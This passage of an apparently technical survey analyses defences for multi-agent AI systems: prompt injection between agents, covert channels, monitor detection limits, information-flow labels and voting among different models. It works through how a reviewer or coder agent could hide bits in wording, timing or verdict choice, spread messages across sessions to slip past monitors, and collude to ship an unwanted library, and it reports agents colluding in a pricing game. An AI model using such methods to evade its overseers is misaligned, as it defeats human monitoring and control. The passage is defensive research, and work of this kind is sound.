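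| Model | Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Graph only | 42.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Graph and rules | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 47.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Graph only | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Graph and rules | 80.4% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 50.1% | 84.3% |
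| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Graph only | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Graph and rules | 78.7% | 54.3% |

ControlValve's full defence blocked many more attacks, but most of the improvement came from the rules. The graph alone added only 7 to 11 percentage points. This matters because the graph is the part that a strategic component cannot influence through persuasion.

The loss in usefulness was large. On the two GPT models, the rules caused more of the loss than the graph did, while on DeepSeek the graph caused nearly all of it. These tasks were hard for any fixed plan, however, because each contained an obstacle that appeared only during the run. In one, the team had to repair a program in which fixing each error revealed the next. A routine that rarely changes, such as review, testing and release, should lose less usefulness. The results also come from Mallick and colleagues, who were testing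 ControlValve against their own rival system.

ControlValve was much better at stopping forbidden actions than at detecting missing ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reduced the success rate of an attack that ran a data-stealing script from 83% to 1%. But attacks that persuaded the orchestrator to leave out a necessary component succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 54% in the undefended system. A graph for the software system must therefore allow release only after review and testing, so that a component cannot persuade the orchestrator to skip them.

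Enforcing a plan on each component separately is not enough either. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents that each used CaMeL, a defence in which an agent writes its plan as a program before it sees any untrusted data. The first agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator then included a summary of the result in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the data to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan.

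Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a hierarchy has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass results on in their requests, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan. Their remedy keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separated channels.

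In a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and separating the channels reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so such defences may lower success rates less as models improve. Even with these defences, untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the system takes.

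### Persistent, strategic and colluding components

Isolation works best against a persistent component when the goal survives in something the operator can separate. Giving each coder private notes would stop one coder from passing its goal to the others, though that coder could still read its own notes the next day. Isolation does nothing about a goal that came from training. A persistent component can also keep searching for a link the operator overlooked, so the list in the first step has to be close to complete.

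A strategic component can stay within its permissions. The coder whose goal is to keep its library needs no forbidden access, because writing code is its job. Kaer's gateway does not inspect the content of permitted requests, and Mallick and colleagues state that their defence does not cover misuse of granted permissions. When they let the malicious component choose whether to report success or failure, it reported success in most of its successful attacks on Kaer. The defence restricted what the planner could learn from a failure, but text in a successful result still reached other components.

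Colluding components can combine their permissions, so an operator should also check what groups of components can do together. At first, the deployer alone could change what customers received. Once the gateway holds the keys, shipping the library requires both a coder and the reviewer, but no other component, because the library breaks no tests. Isolation cannot remove the link between those two without stopping the work, and they may use it to pass hidden information along with the code. The Kaer experiments had only one malicious component, so they do not measure how much collusion weakens the defence.

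### Why the planner is the hardest component to isolate

The planner needs links to the components it directs. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes the usual design, in which only the orchestrator has a view of the whole system and the components below it have no information about each other. This limits what a captured worker can do, but it also makes the orchestrator a single point of control. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a compromised orchestrator as controlling the instructions every agent receives, how their answers are combined, and the tools that make changes. An operator can move the tools behind a gateway, but it is much harder to take away the planner's control over what the other components work on, because assigning that work is its job.

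The defences above also depend on a trustworthy planner. Kaer treats its planner and orchestrator as trusted. If a captured planner wrote ControlValve's graph, it could permit the route it needed. In the software system, a person could write the graph once, since most tasks follow the same path. With a fixed graph, work whose steps change along the way would probably suffer the losses in the table.

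A planner that cannot change the graph can still choose the tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a compromised planner may learn which actions a policy allows and combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. The planner in the software system could create ten reasonable tasks that each make the unwanted library a little harder to remove.

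Isolation can make such a plan harder to notice, because each component sees only its own fragment. In one design that *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* examined, the system carried out a finished plan without checking again whether it was safe. The operator could give the reviewer the original bug reports as well as the code, so that it can check whether anyone asked for a library. But any instruction an outsider had planted in those reports would then reach the reviewer directly.

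## Restricting what components can tell one another

A coder and the reviewer have to communicate, so if both aim to keep the unwanted library, they can use that link to plan together. The operator can still limit what they send each other. Computer scientists have studied how to set such limits since the 1970s, originally for ordinary programs.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program has to read the data to be useful, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves the customer no evidence to examine.

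Lampson listed ways for data to get out even after the customer has blocked all unauthorised access. Some are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can open. Others use parts of the system that nobody designed for communication:

- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a bill, so the program can encode data in the amount.
- **File locks.** Some systems refuse to open a file that another program is using. The program can open and close a file in a pattern, and the owner can read the pattern by trying to open the same file.
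- **System load.** The program can vary how heavily it uses the disk, and the owner can watch how fast the machine runs. This channel is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

Lampson called the first a legitimate channel, the second a storage channel and the third a covert channel. Later writers use "covert channel" for any path that carries information in violation of the system's rules. The package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

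His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He considered it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. A looser rule lets the program call others if the customer either trusts them or confines them too. For leaks through the bill and the system load, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could only accept or reject it. To mask the system load, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity.

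Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he acknowledged that masking could take a lot of resources. His less demanding fallback was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the remaining channels.

### When both ends are strategic

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) changes two of Lampson's assumptions. First, the customer can no longer produce the bill or check it exactly, and can only judge whether the amount is plausible. Second, the program and its owner are learned agents that reason about each other. They share enough background knowledge to expect the same things to stand out, as two people who have to meet in a strange city might both go to the main station. Game theorists call such choices Schelling points.

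The customer then loses masking and has only the fallback. Schroeder de Witt argues that capping a channel's capacity still limits how much information a strategic program can leak, but no longer limits the harm. An ordinary program does not seek out the most damaging part of a record to leak. A strategic one can pick the most damaging fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and use the whole channel for it. If the owner also expects that fact, the program does not have to indicate which question it is answering, and one bit (a single yes or no) may be enough.

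A limit on capacity still supports a conclusion about harm if the operator can establish at least one of three facts:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The channel carries less than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

The third condition is realistic when harm requires a lot of information, such as a whole customer database, but very demanding when harm depends on one fact. A yes-or-no fact that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is true in 1% of cases has about 0.08 bits. To let through less information than that, the operator would practically have to remove the channel.

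More capable AI also gives the operator better monitors. Schroeder de Witt argues that these mostly help to find and narrow channels, while more capable agents get better at using whatever capacity is left. He does not measure this, but he cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions without agreeing on them first.

The argument is most convincing for secrets, where the harm occurs as soon as the information arrives. Capture usually requires a further step. If a coder secretly tells the reviewer which change contains the library, someone still has to ship the library, and the operator can inspect the product first. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that designers should limit what components can achieve together even if some hidden communication gets through.

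### How much a restricted link can carry

When a sender chooses one of k permitted messages, the receiver learns at most log₂ k bits. A series of n messages therefore carries at most

n × log₂ k bits.

Suppose the operator replaces the reviewer's written comments with a choice of 16 fixed verdicts, such as "approved" or "test missing". Each verdict carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the reviewer sends one coder 100 verdicts a day, the link carries at most 400 bits a day. A secret plan of 2,000 bits, about 250 characters of ordinary text, would take at least five days to send.

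With free text, the reviewer could write the whole plan in one comment. If it had to hide the plan from a reader, it could encode one bit in each sentence by choosing between two equally natural wordings. A comment of 20 sentences would then carry 20 hidden bits, and 100 such comments would carry all 2,000 bits in a day.

The 400-bit limit counts only the content of the verdicts. The reviewer may also be able to choose which of the coder's changes to judge next and exactly when to send each verdict.

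| What the reviewer chooses | Options | Bits per verdict | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verdict to send | 16 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Which of eight waiting changes to judge next | 8 | 3.0 | 300 |
| In which second of a minute to send it | 60 | 5.9 | 590 |
| **All three** | **7,680** | **12.9** | **1,290** |

With all three, sending the plan takes little more than a day and a half. These are upper limits on what the reviewer can hide, and the verdicts will probably carry much less than their limit because the reviewer also has to do its job. If only two of the 16 verdicts would look reasonable for a typical change, the choice between them hides 1 bit, and sending the plan through verdicts alone takes 20 days. The reviewer's job doesn't depend on when it replies, so it can use nearly all of the timing channel for hidden messages, and an operator who restricts only the wording leaves this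 larger channel open.

Older security standards would have accepted any of these rates. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings and rates above 100 as high. One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, or 216 times what the 16 verdicts carry. Sending the plan at that rate would take 33 minutes. The guideline also recommends being able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, but that threshold is still over 20 times the verdicts' rate.

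A rate can also be misleading when the message is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, its second two, its third four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero because n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 units of time, but it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units. They therefore propose that designers also state how long a message they will tolerate, how quickly it may be sent and how accurately.

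For the software system, such a limit would have to be very strict. The 400 bits are too few to send a long plan quickly, but marking each of the day's 100 changes with a hidden yes or no takes only 100 of them. If the components already share the same goals, they may not need to send anything else.

The five-day plan also depends on the coder keeping the first day's bits until the fifth. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. If the operator clears the coder's notes every night, the coder can't receive a plan longer than one day's capacity unless it saves the pieces elsewhere, such as in code comments.

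### Throughput and detectability

A component usually has to change its behaviour to send hidden messages, and sending more requires a larger change. Suppose the reviewer normally approves 80% of the changes it reviews. If it starts using every approval as a 1 and every rejection as a 0, it will approve about half of them, which the operator would soon notice. If it uses only every twentieth verdict this way, its approval rate falls to 78.5%, which is easy to miss, but it sends only 5 bits a day, so the 2,000-bit plan takes 400 days to send.

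Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, states the limit on detection for a monitor that sees only messages, tool calls and timing:

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here α is the rate of false alarms the operator accepts, and ε measures how far the colluding components' behaviour departs from normal behaviour (the relative entropy between the two). With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, the monitor catches at most 6% of cases, however it analyses the records.

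Ghanem infers that there is a rate of hidden communication below which monitoring is little better than guessing. Giving components more tools makes hidden messages harder to detect, because components can spread the same message over more kinds of behaviour. He has proposed an experiment to find the threshold but has not yet reported measurements. The trade-off between communication rate and detectability also has exceptions. Researchers have designed hidden messages that leave no statistical trace, under strong assumptions about what the sender and receiver share.

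Monitoring for longer can help the operator. If the verdicts are independent, their departures from normal add up, so a reviewer that departs by 0.005 each day reaches 0.5 after 100 days. This raises the upper limit on detection from 6% to 51%, though a real monitor may do worse. The operator gains this benefit only by analysing the whole period together. Ghanem warns that monitors that start afresh with every session largely miss a message spread over several sessions.

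### Fixed formats, rewriting and delay

Fixed message formats are the most direct way to reduce k. They work particularly well against a hijacked component. A planted sentence spreads when one component repeats it and another reads it as an instruction. A reviewer that can only send one of 16 fixed verdicts can't repeat the sentence. It could still encode the sentence in a series of verdicts, but the coder would already have to know how to decode them.

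Formats can also restrict what a component learns from outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries 1 bit, a choice from a list carries somewhat more, and free text has no fixed limit. In the paper's design, a separate model without tools reads the untrusted text and answers in the permitted type. This would let the planner in the software system learn whether a bug report describes a crash, without reading the report. The main tests left out this restriction, so they do not show how much it hinders the system.

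Fixed message formats are likely to do the most harm when a problem is unusual. A reviewer that finds a new kind of security flaw may only be able to send "other problem", and the coder then has to guess what the flaw is. Formats also do little to restrict what the coder sends to the reviewer, because the coder has to send code. A fixed program can standardise the spacing and layout, but the coder still chooses the names and the structure.

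Where free text is necessary, a separate component can rewrite each message in its own words. This should destroy a code that depends on exact wording, like the 20 sentences with two versions each, but it does not destroy one that depends on meaning. A reviewer that has found eight real flaws and mentions three can convey 5.8 bits through its choice among the 56 possible combinations, and a faithful rewriter will preserve that choice. Schroeder de Witt cites work showing that codes based on meaning can survive paraphrasing, and other work in which even simple paraphrasing made the system significantly less useful.

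The rewriter also becomes a risk, since it reads every message and can change any of them. If it has its own goal, it is better placed to influence the system than most of the components it is supposed to restrict.

Delaying and batching messages limits what a component can signal through timing. A gateway could hold all verdicts, sort them by change number and deliver them once an hour. This would hide the exact second at which the reviewer sent each verdict and the order in which it worked. The reviewer could still choose which hourly batch a verdict goes into, unless the gateway also fixed the number of verdicts per batch. But agents often answer within minutes, so each message would wait most of an hour, and a change that takes six messages to settle would take nearly six hours.

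Adding random noise is another option, and Moskowitz and Kang calculated how much it can slow a system. In their example, a shared database accepts an update only if every user agrees, so one user can send a secret signal by refusing. The system can obscure the signal by adding random refusals. If each of 15 users refuses at random with probability p, an update that no one deliberately refuses takes 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average. That is about 5 attempts when p is 10% and about 28 when it is 20%.

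They recommend a cheaper device, the pump, for links that should carry information in only one direction. Even a one-way link usually needs confirmations that messages have arrived, and the receiver could send hidden information back by varying when it confirms. The pump stores each message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the receiver's recent average delay. This slows communication only slightly when both sides work at a similar pace. The pump would suit the link from the tester to the deployer, which has no need to send anything back, but it would do little between the coder and the reviewer, which have to answer each other.

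### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control restricts messages according to where their content came from. Every piece of data carries a label, anything made from that data inherits the label, and a fixed program checks the label before the data goes anywhere.

Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. The fixed program then enforces two main rules:

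- A component may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- A component may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The first rule would stop most useful work if a planner had to read every email or web page. The Fides planner therefore stores restricted text under a name and can pass it on without reading it. For example, it can put three emails into a chat message without an instruction in one of them affecting its plan.

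They tested this on 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner with no rules and never when the rules were in force. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
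| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovered part of the loss in every task category except travel, where the rules had caused no loss and GPT-4o handled the hidden text badly. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, so the loss is probably smaller still with current models. Some of the loss is intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

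The labels also have to stay attached when one component hands work to another, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats as a separate problem. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that follows labels such as "sensitive data" and "external send" through the chain of messages and tool calls, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the chain. If one agent reads a password file, a second rewrites the contents and a third prepares an email, the defence blocks the email even though each step looks harmless on its own.

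On four sets of harmful tasks, the defense reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task, and lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 4 to 5 percentage points. When attackers also disguised their requests with known jailbreak methods, 19% to 32% of attacks succeeded. A likely weak point is that a language model assigns some of the labels, although fixed rules then decide what to block.

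Labels also tend to spread until they cover nearly everything, a problem known as label creep. In the software system, the planner reads bug reports from outside, so its task descriptions count as untrusted, and so does the code the coders write from them. The deployer could then never release anything under the first rule.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a team's layout affects the spread of labels through randomly generated tasks. The simulation tracked only the labels and used no language models. Labels spread furthest when messages passed through intermediaries. With five working agents and 4 sensitive steps out of 20, the share of steps under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents were linked directly.

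This conflicts with the advice to remove links, since a team with few links has to pass more through its hubs. Direct links between all agents would keep the labels narrower, but 5 agents would need 10 links and 20 agents would need 190, and the operator would have to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. But no layout prevented it, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a safe way to remove labels.

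*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the two established ways to do this. Declassification permits the release of particular confidential information, and endorsement lets a system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. In the software system, endorsement would naturally happen at the review, after which the code counts as trusted. The reviewer could then clear the label from any change by approving it. An operator who does not trust the reviewer would have to give this power to a person, or at least also require a fixed set of tests.

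Labels also protect less against a component with its own goal than against a hijacked one. Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy. A goal that came from training has no outside source, so a coder that acts on it still produces data with a trusted label. The confidentiality rule still restricts such a coder, because a fixed program enforces it. But the guarantee does not cover what others can infer from the timing or order of the coder's tool calls, which a strategic component would probably use to communicate.

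### Coordination without messages

Components can sometimes coordinate through their ordinary work, which even a perfect limit on hidden messages would not prevent. In Anthropic's pricing game, all the agents paid the same wholesale price. Customers in this type of game go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices through a public listings board. When they had a private channel, one said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

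Agents without such a channel can keep prices up without a code. Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and every seller charges $15. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 wins all the customers for one round, but the others see the cut on the board and match it, and from then on everyone earns slightly less. A seller that expects this response has little reason to cut. The operator could publish prices late, so that a cut would be profitable for longer, but customers need current prices.

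The result without direct channels is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreement. Anthropic classes it as collusion but does not give the price level, and fierce competition would also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price. The result still shows that agents can align their behaviour closely when they share only the information that the task requires.

A coder and a reviewer could do the same with the unwanted library. If both want to keep it, the coder can add it and the reviewer can approve the change. They don't need a hidden message, because the reviewer can see the library in the submitted code. Tighter limits on their messages would mainly hurt honest components, which may need an open, recorded channel to report a problem. The operator has a better chance of keeping the library out if the reviewer does not share the coder's goal, which is more likely if the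 two run on different models.

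## Duplicating components with different models

An operator who suspects that the reviewer shares a coder's goal can give each change to several reviewers and compare their verdicts. Components that do the same job, called replicas, protect the system only if most of them still work correctly when one fails, and replicas that run on the same model often fail together.

### How many replicas a vote needs

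Suppose n replicas answer the same question and a trusted program counts their answers. If at most f of them are wrong, the right ones form a majority as long as

n ≥ 2f + 1.

Two good reviewers out of three can therefore outvote a bad one, and three out of five can outvote two. In the software system, the gateway could send each change to three reviewers and merge it if at least two approve. Voting suits reviewers because their verdicts are easy to compare. Three coders would write different programs for the same task, so the gateway would have to compare what the programs do.

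The components need more replicas if no trusted program counts the votes and they have to agree by sending one another messages. A faulty component can then tell different partners different things, which is a Byzantine fault. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals around a city who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. With ordinary messages, f traitors make this impossible unless

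n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot cope with one traitor among them. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if ordered to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

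Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three end up with the same three versions and attack.

Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement, because they let a lieutenant prove what the commander ordered. But they only guarantee that loyal generals act alike. If the generals want to follow the majority's opinion about whether to attack, traitors must still be a minority.

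The simpler threshold is sufficient in the software system because the gateway sends every reviewer the same change and collects each verdict directly, so no reviewer can give two versions of its answer. Three reviewers are then enough to tolerate one fault, but the operator needs more if reviews must continue while one reviewer is being reset.

### Copies of one model count as one

Both thresholds limit the number of faulty replicas, and a goal learned in training can make many replicas faulty at once. With four replicas, the system can tolerate one fault under either threshold. Suppose training has given model A an unwanted goal that models B, C and D do not have.

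| Models the four replicas run on | Faulty replicas | Within the limit of one? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 4 | No |
| A, A, B, C | 2 | No |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | Yes |

Running more copies of the same models doesn't help. If one of three models is bad, twelve replicas spread evenly over them include four faulty ones, and reaching agreement by ordinary messages with four faults requires 13 replicas. Lamport and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof. They have each of three generals simulate up to a third of a larger army, and show that if the larger army could cope with that many traitors, three generals could cope with one.

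The operator should therefore count separately trained models instead of running instances. Even that count may be too high, because model D might be a modified version of model A that still has A's goal.

### Why separately built components fail together

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of flawed changes, and any one of them can block a change. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw 0.1% of the time:

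0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three. All three reviewers then miss the same 3% of flawed changes (30% of 10%). Their other misses rarely coincide, so together they miss about 3%, thirty times as many as the operator expected.

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests before entering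 the experiment.

In a million further tests, six versions never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed together. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and also found that the versions did not fail independently. They used the original specification and obtained 48 working versions from five agent tools, in three programming languages. At least two versions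 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent tool often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

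### The mathematics of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee explained such results by noting that some cases are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a version fails on a particular case. If two versions have the same θ on every case, and nothing else links their failures, the chance that both fail on a random case is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only when all cases are equally hard, so in practice the two versions fail together more often than that.

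Suppose 90% of flawed changes are short and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are long, and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Every reviewer still misses 10% overall. The miss rate has a squared mean of 1% and a variance of 2.25%, so two reviewers both miss 3.25% of flaws. Three reviewers all miss about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, which may find different cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to a component that writes code and another that checks it. If a and b are their chances of failing on a given case, then

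P(both fail) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when both reviewers find the same cases hard and negative when one is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a second reviewer is good at long changes but misses 55% of flaws in a different tenth of the changes and 5% everywhere else. Only 0.75% of flaws then get past both reviewers, fewer than if their misses were independent. Deliberately different methods can therefore catch more flaws than independent copies of one method.

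### When a component chooses the cases

These averages assume that flaws occur at random. A strategic coder could put the unwanted library only in long changes, where all three reviewers miss it about 17% of the time (0.55³), ten times the average for the same reviewers. The coder wouldn't need to know anything about the reviewers' models, because it could submit harmless mistakes of different kinds and see which ones passed.

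Models may also be most alike on unusual cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. None of these programs was written to exploit a shared weakness, but the result suggests that a component trying to exploit one would look for it in edge cases.

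The harm a captured reviewer does depends on the voting rule. The table shows how many flawed changes get through with the earlier reviewers, who each miss 10% of flaws.

| Reviewers and rule | Misses independent | 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest, all must approve | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Three honest, two must approve | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| One captured, all must approve | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| One captured, two must approve | 19.0% | 16.5% |

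The last row shows a limit of the 2f + 1 threshold, which relies on the other reviewers always being right. If the captured reviewer approves everything, a flawed change needs only one more approval, so it gets through whenever either honest reviewer approves it by mistake.

Requiring all three to approve is much safer in this respect, but it lets a captured reviewer block every change until the coders add the library. This rule also stops more good changes. If each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the three together stop about 14%. The operator could avoid both problems by merging only unanimous approvals and sending split verdicts to a person, who would have to spend time reviewing them.

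### How alike language models are

The 18 of 30 copies of one model that chose the same branch name are one example of agents making the same choice. In another, Anthropic told a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half decided to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another.

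Different models are less alike than copies of one model, but their errors are still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

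Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If this pattern continues, replacing every reviewer with a more accurate model would reduce each one's misses but make the remaining misses more likely to coincide.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong on the same question. The figure matters most when a vote has several options, because wrong votes spread across different options rarely form a majority. A reviewer that can only approve or reject can miss a flaw only by approving, so the operator needs to know how often the reviewers miss the same flaws.

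A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

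Weak models, the lowest of which scored 57.7%, also pulled the vote down. The average model scored about 75%, so the vote still beat a typical member by almost ten points. Fifteen independent models with that average would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. An operator would do better to use the best model alone unless they feared that it had its own goal, in which case they might accept losing six points to avoid depending on it.

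Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain from voting among programs on programming tasks with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. The vote among five achieved 44% of the expected gain, but only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving copies of one model different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models.

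Votes among five programs from one model were still right more often overall, 94% of the time. This may be because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed an initial screening. An operator should therefore not accept a much weaker model just to add variety.

Voting helped more in Ron and colleagues' experiment. They formed every group of three from the 48 versions and found that the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting prevented most of the failures caused by one unusually bad version, but not the failures that several versions shared. This is encouraging if only one component has an unwanted goal, because that component resembles the unusually bad version, but voting offers no protection if the others have the same goal.

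All these studies measured errors. Two models could make different mistakes in code and still have learned similar goals from similar training, or they could make the same mistakes without sharing a goal. Low error correlation is therefore better evidence against shared blind spots than against a shared goal.

### Agreement among language-model agents

Some designs have agents discuss a question until they agree, without a program that counts their votes. Three recent studies tested such designs with faulty agents, but they used very different kinds of fault.

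| Study | Faulty members | Was there a correct answer to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Planted: instructions to prevent agreement | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not planted: weaker models that made mistakes | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | One planted adversary and two weaker models | Yes |

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. The group could settle on any of these, and no agent had a reason to prefer one. Even without a faulty member, only 41.6% of groups reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

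Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present also made them agree less often. With the larger of the two models tested, groups with no saboteurs agreed 75.4% of the time without the warning and 59.1% with it. Real saboteurs reduced the success rate further, mostly by stopping the group from finishing. They rarely led it to a wrong number, but unlike a Byzantine component, they could not send different messages to different agents. The two models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well agree more reliably.

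Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much more optimistic result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Their groups of seven could tolerate six faulty agents, far more than the two allowed by the 3f + 1 threshold. Each agent states its confidence and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. With all agents connected, such groups correctly answered nine of ten school mathematics problems, but only three of ten questions about whether requests were safe.

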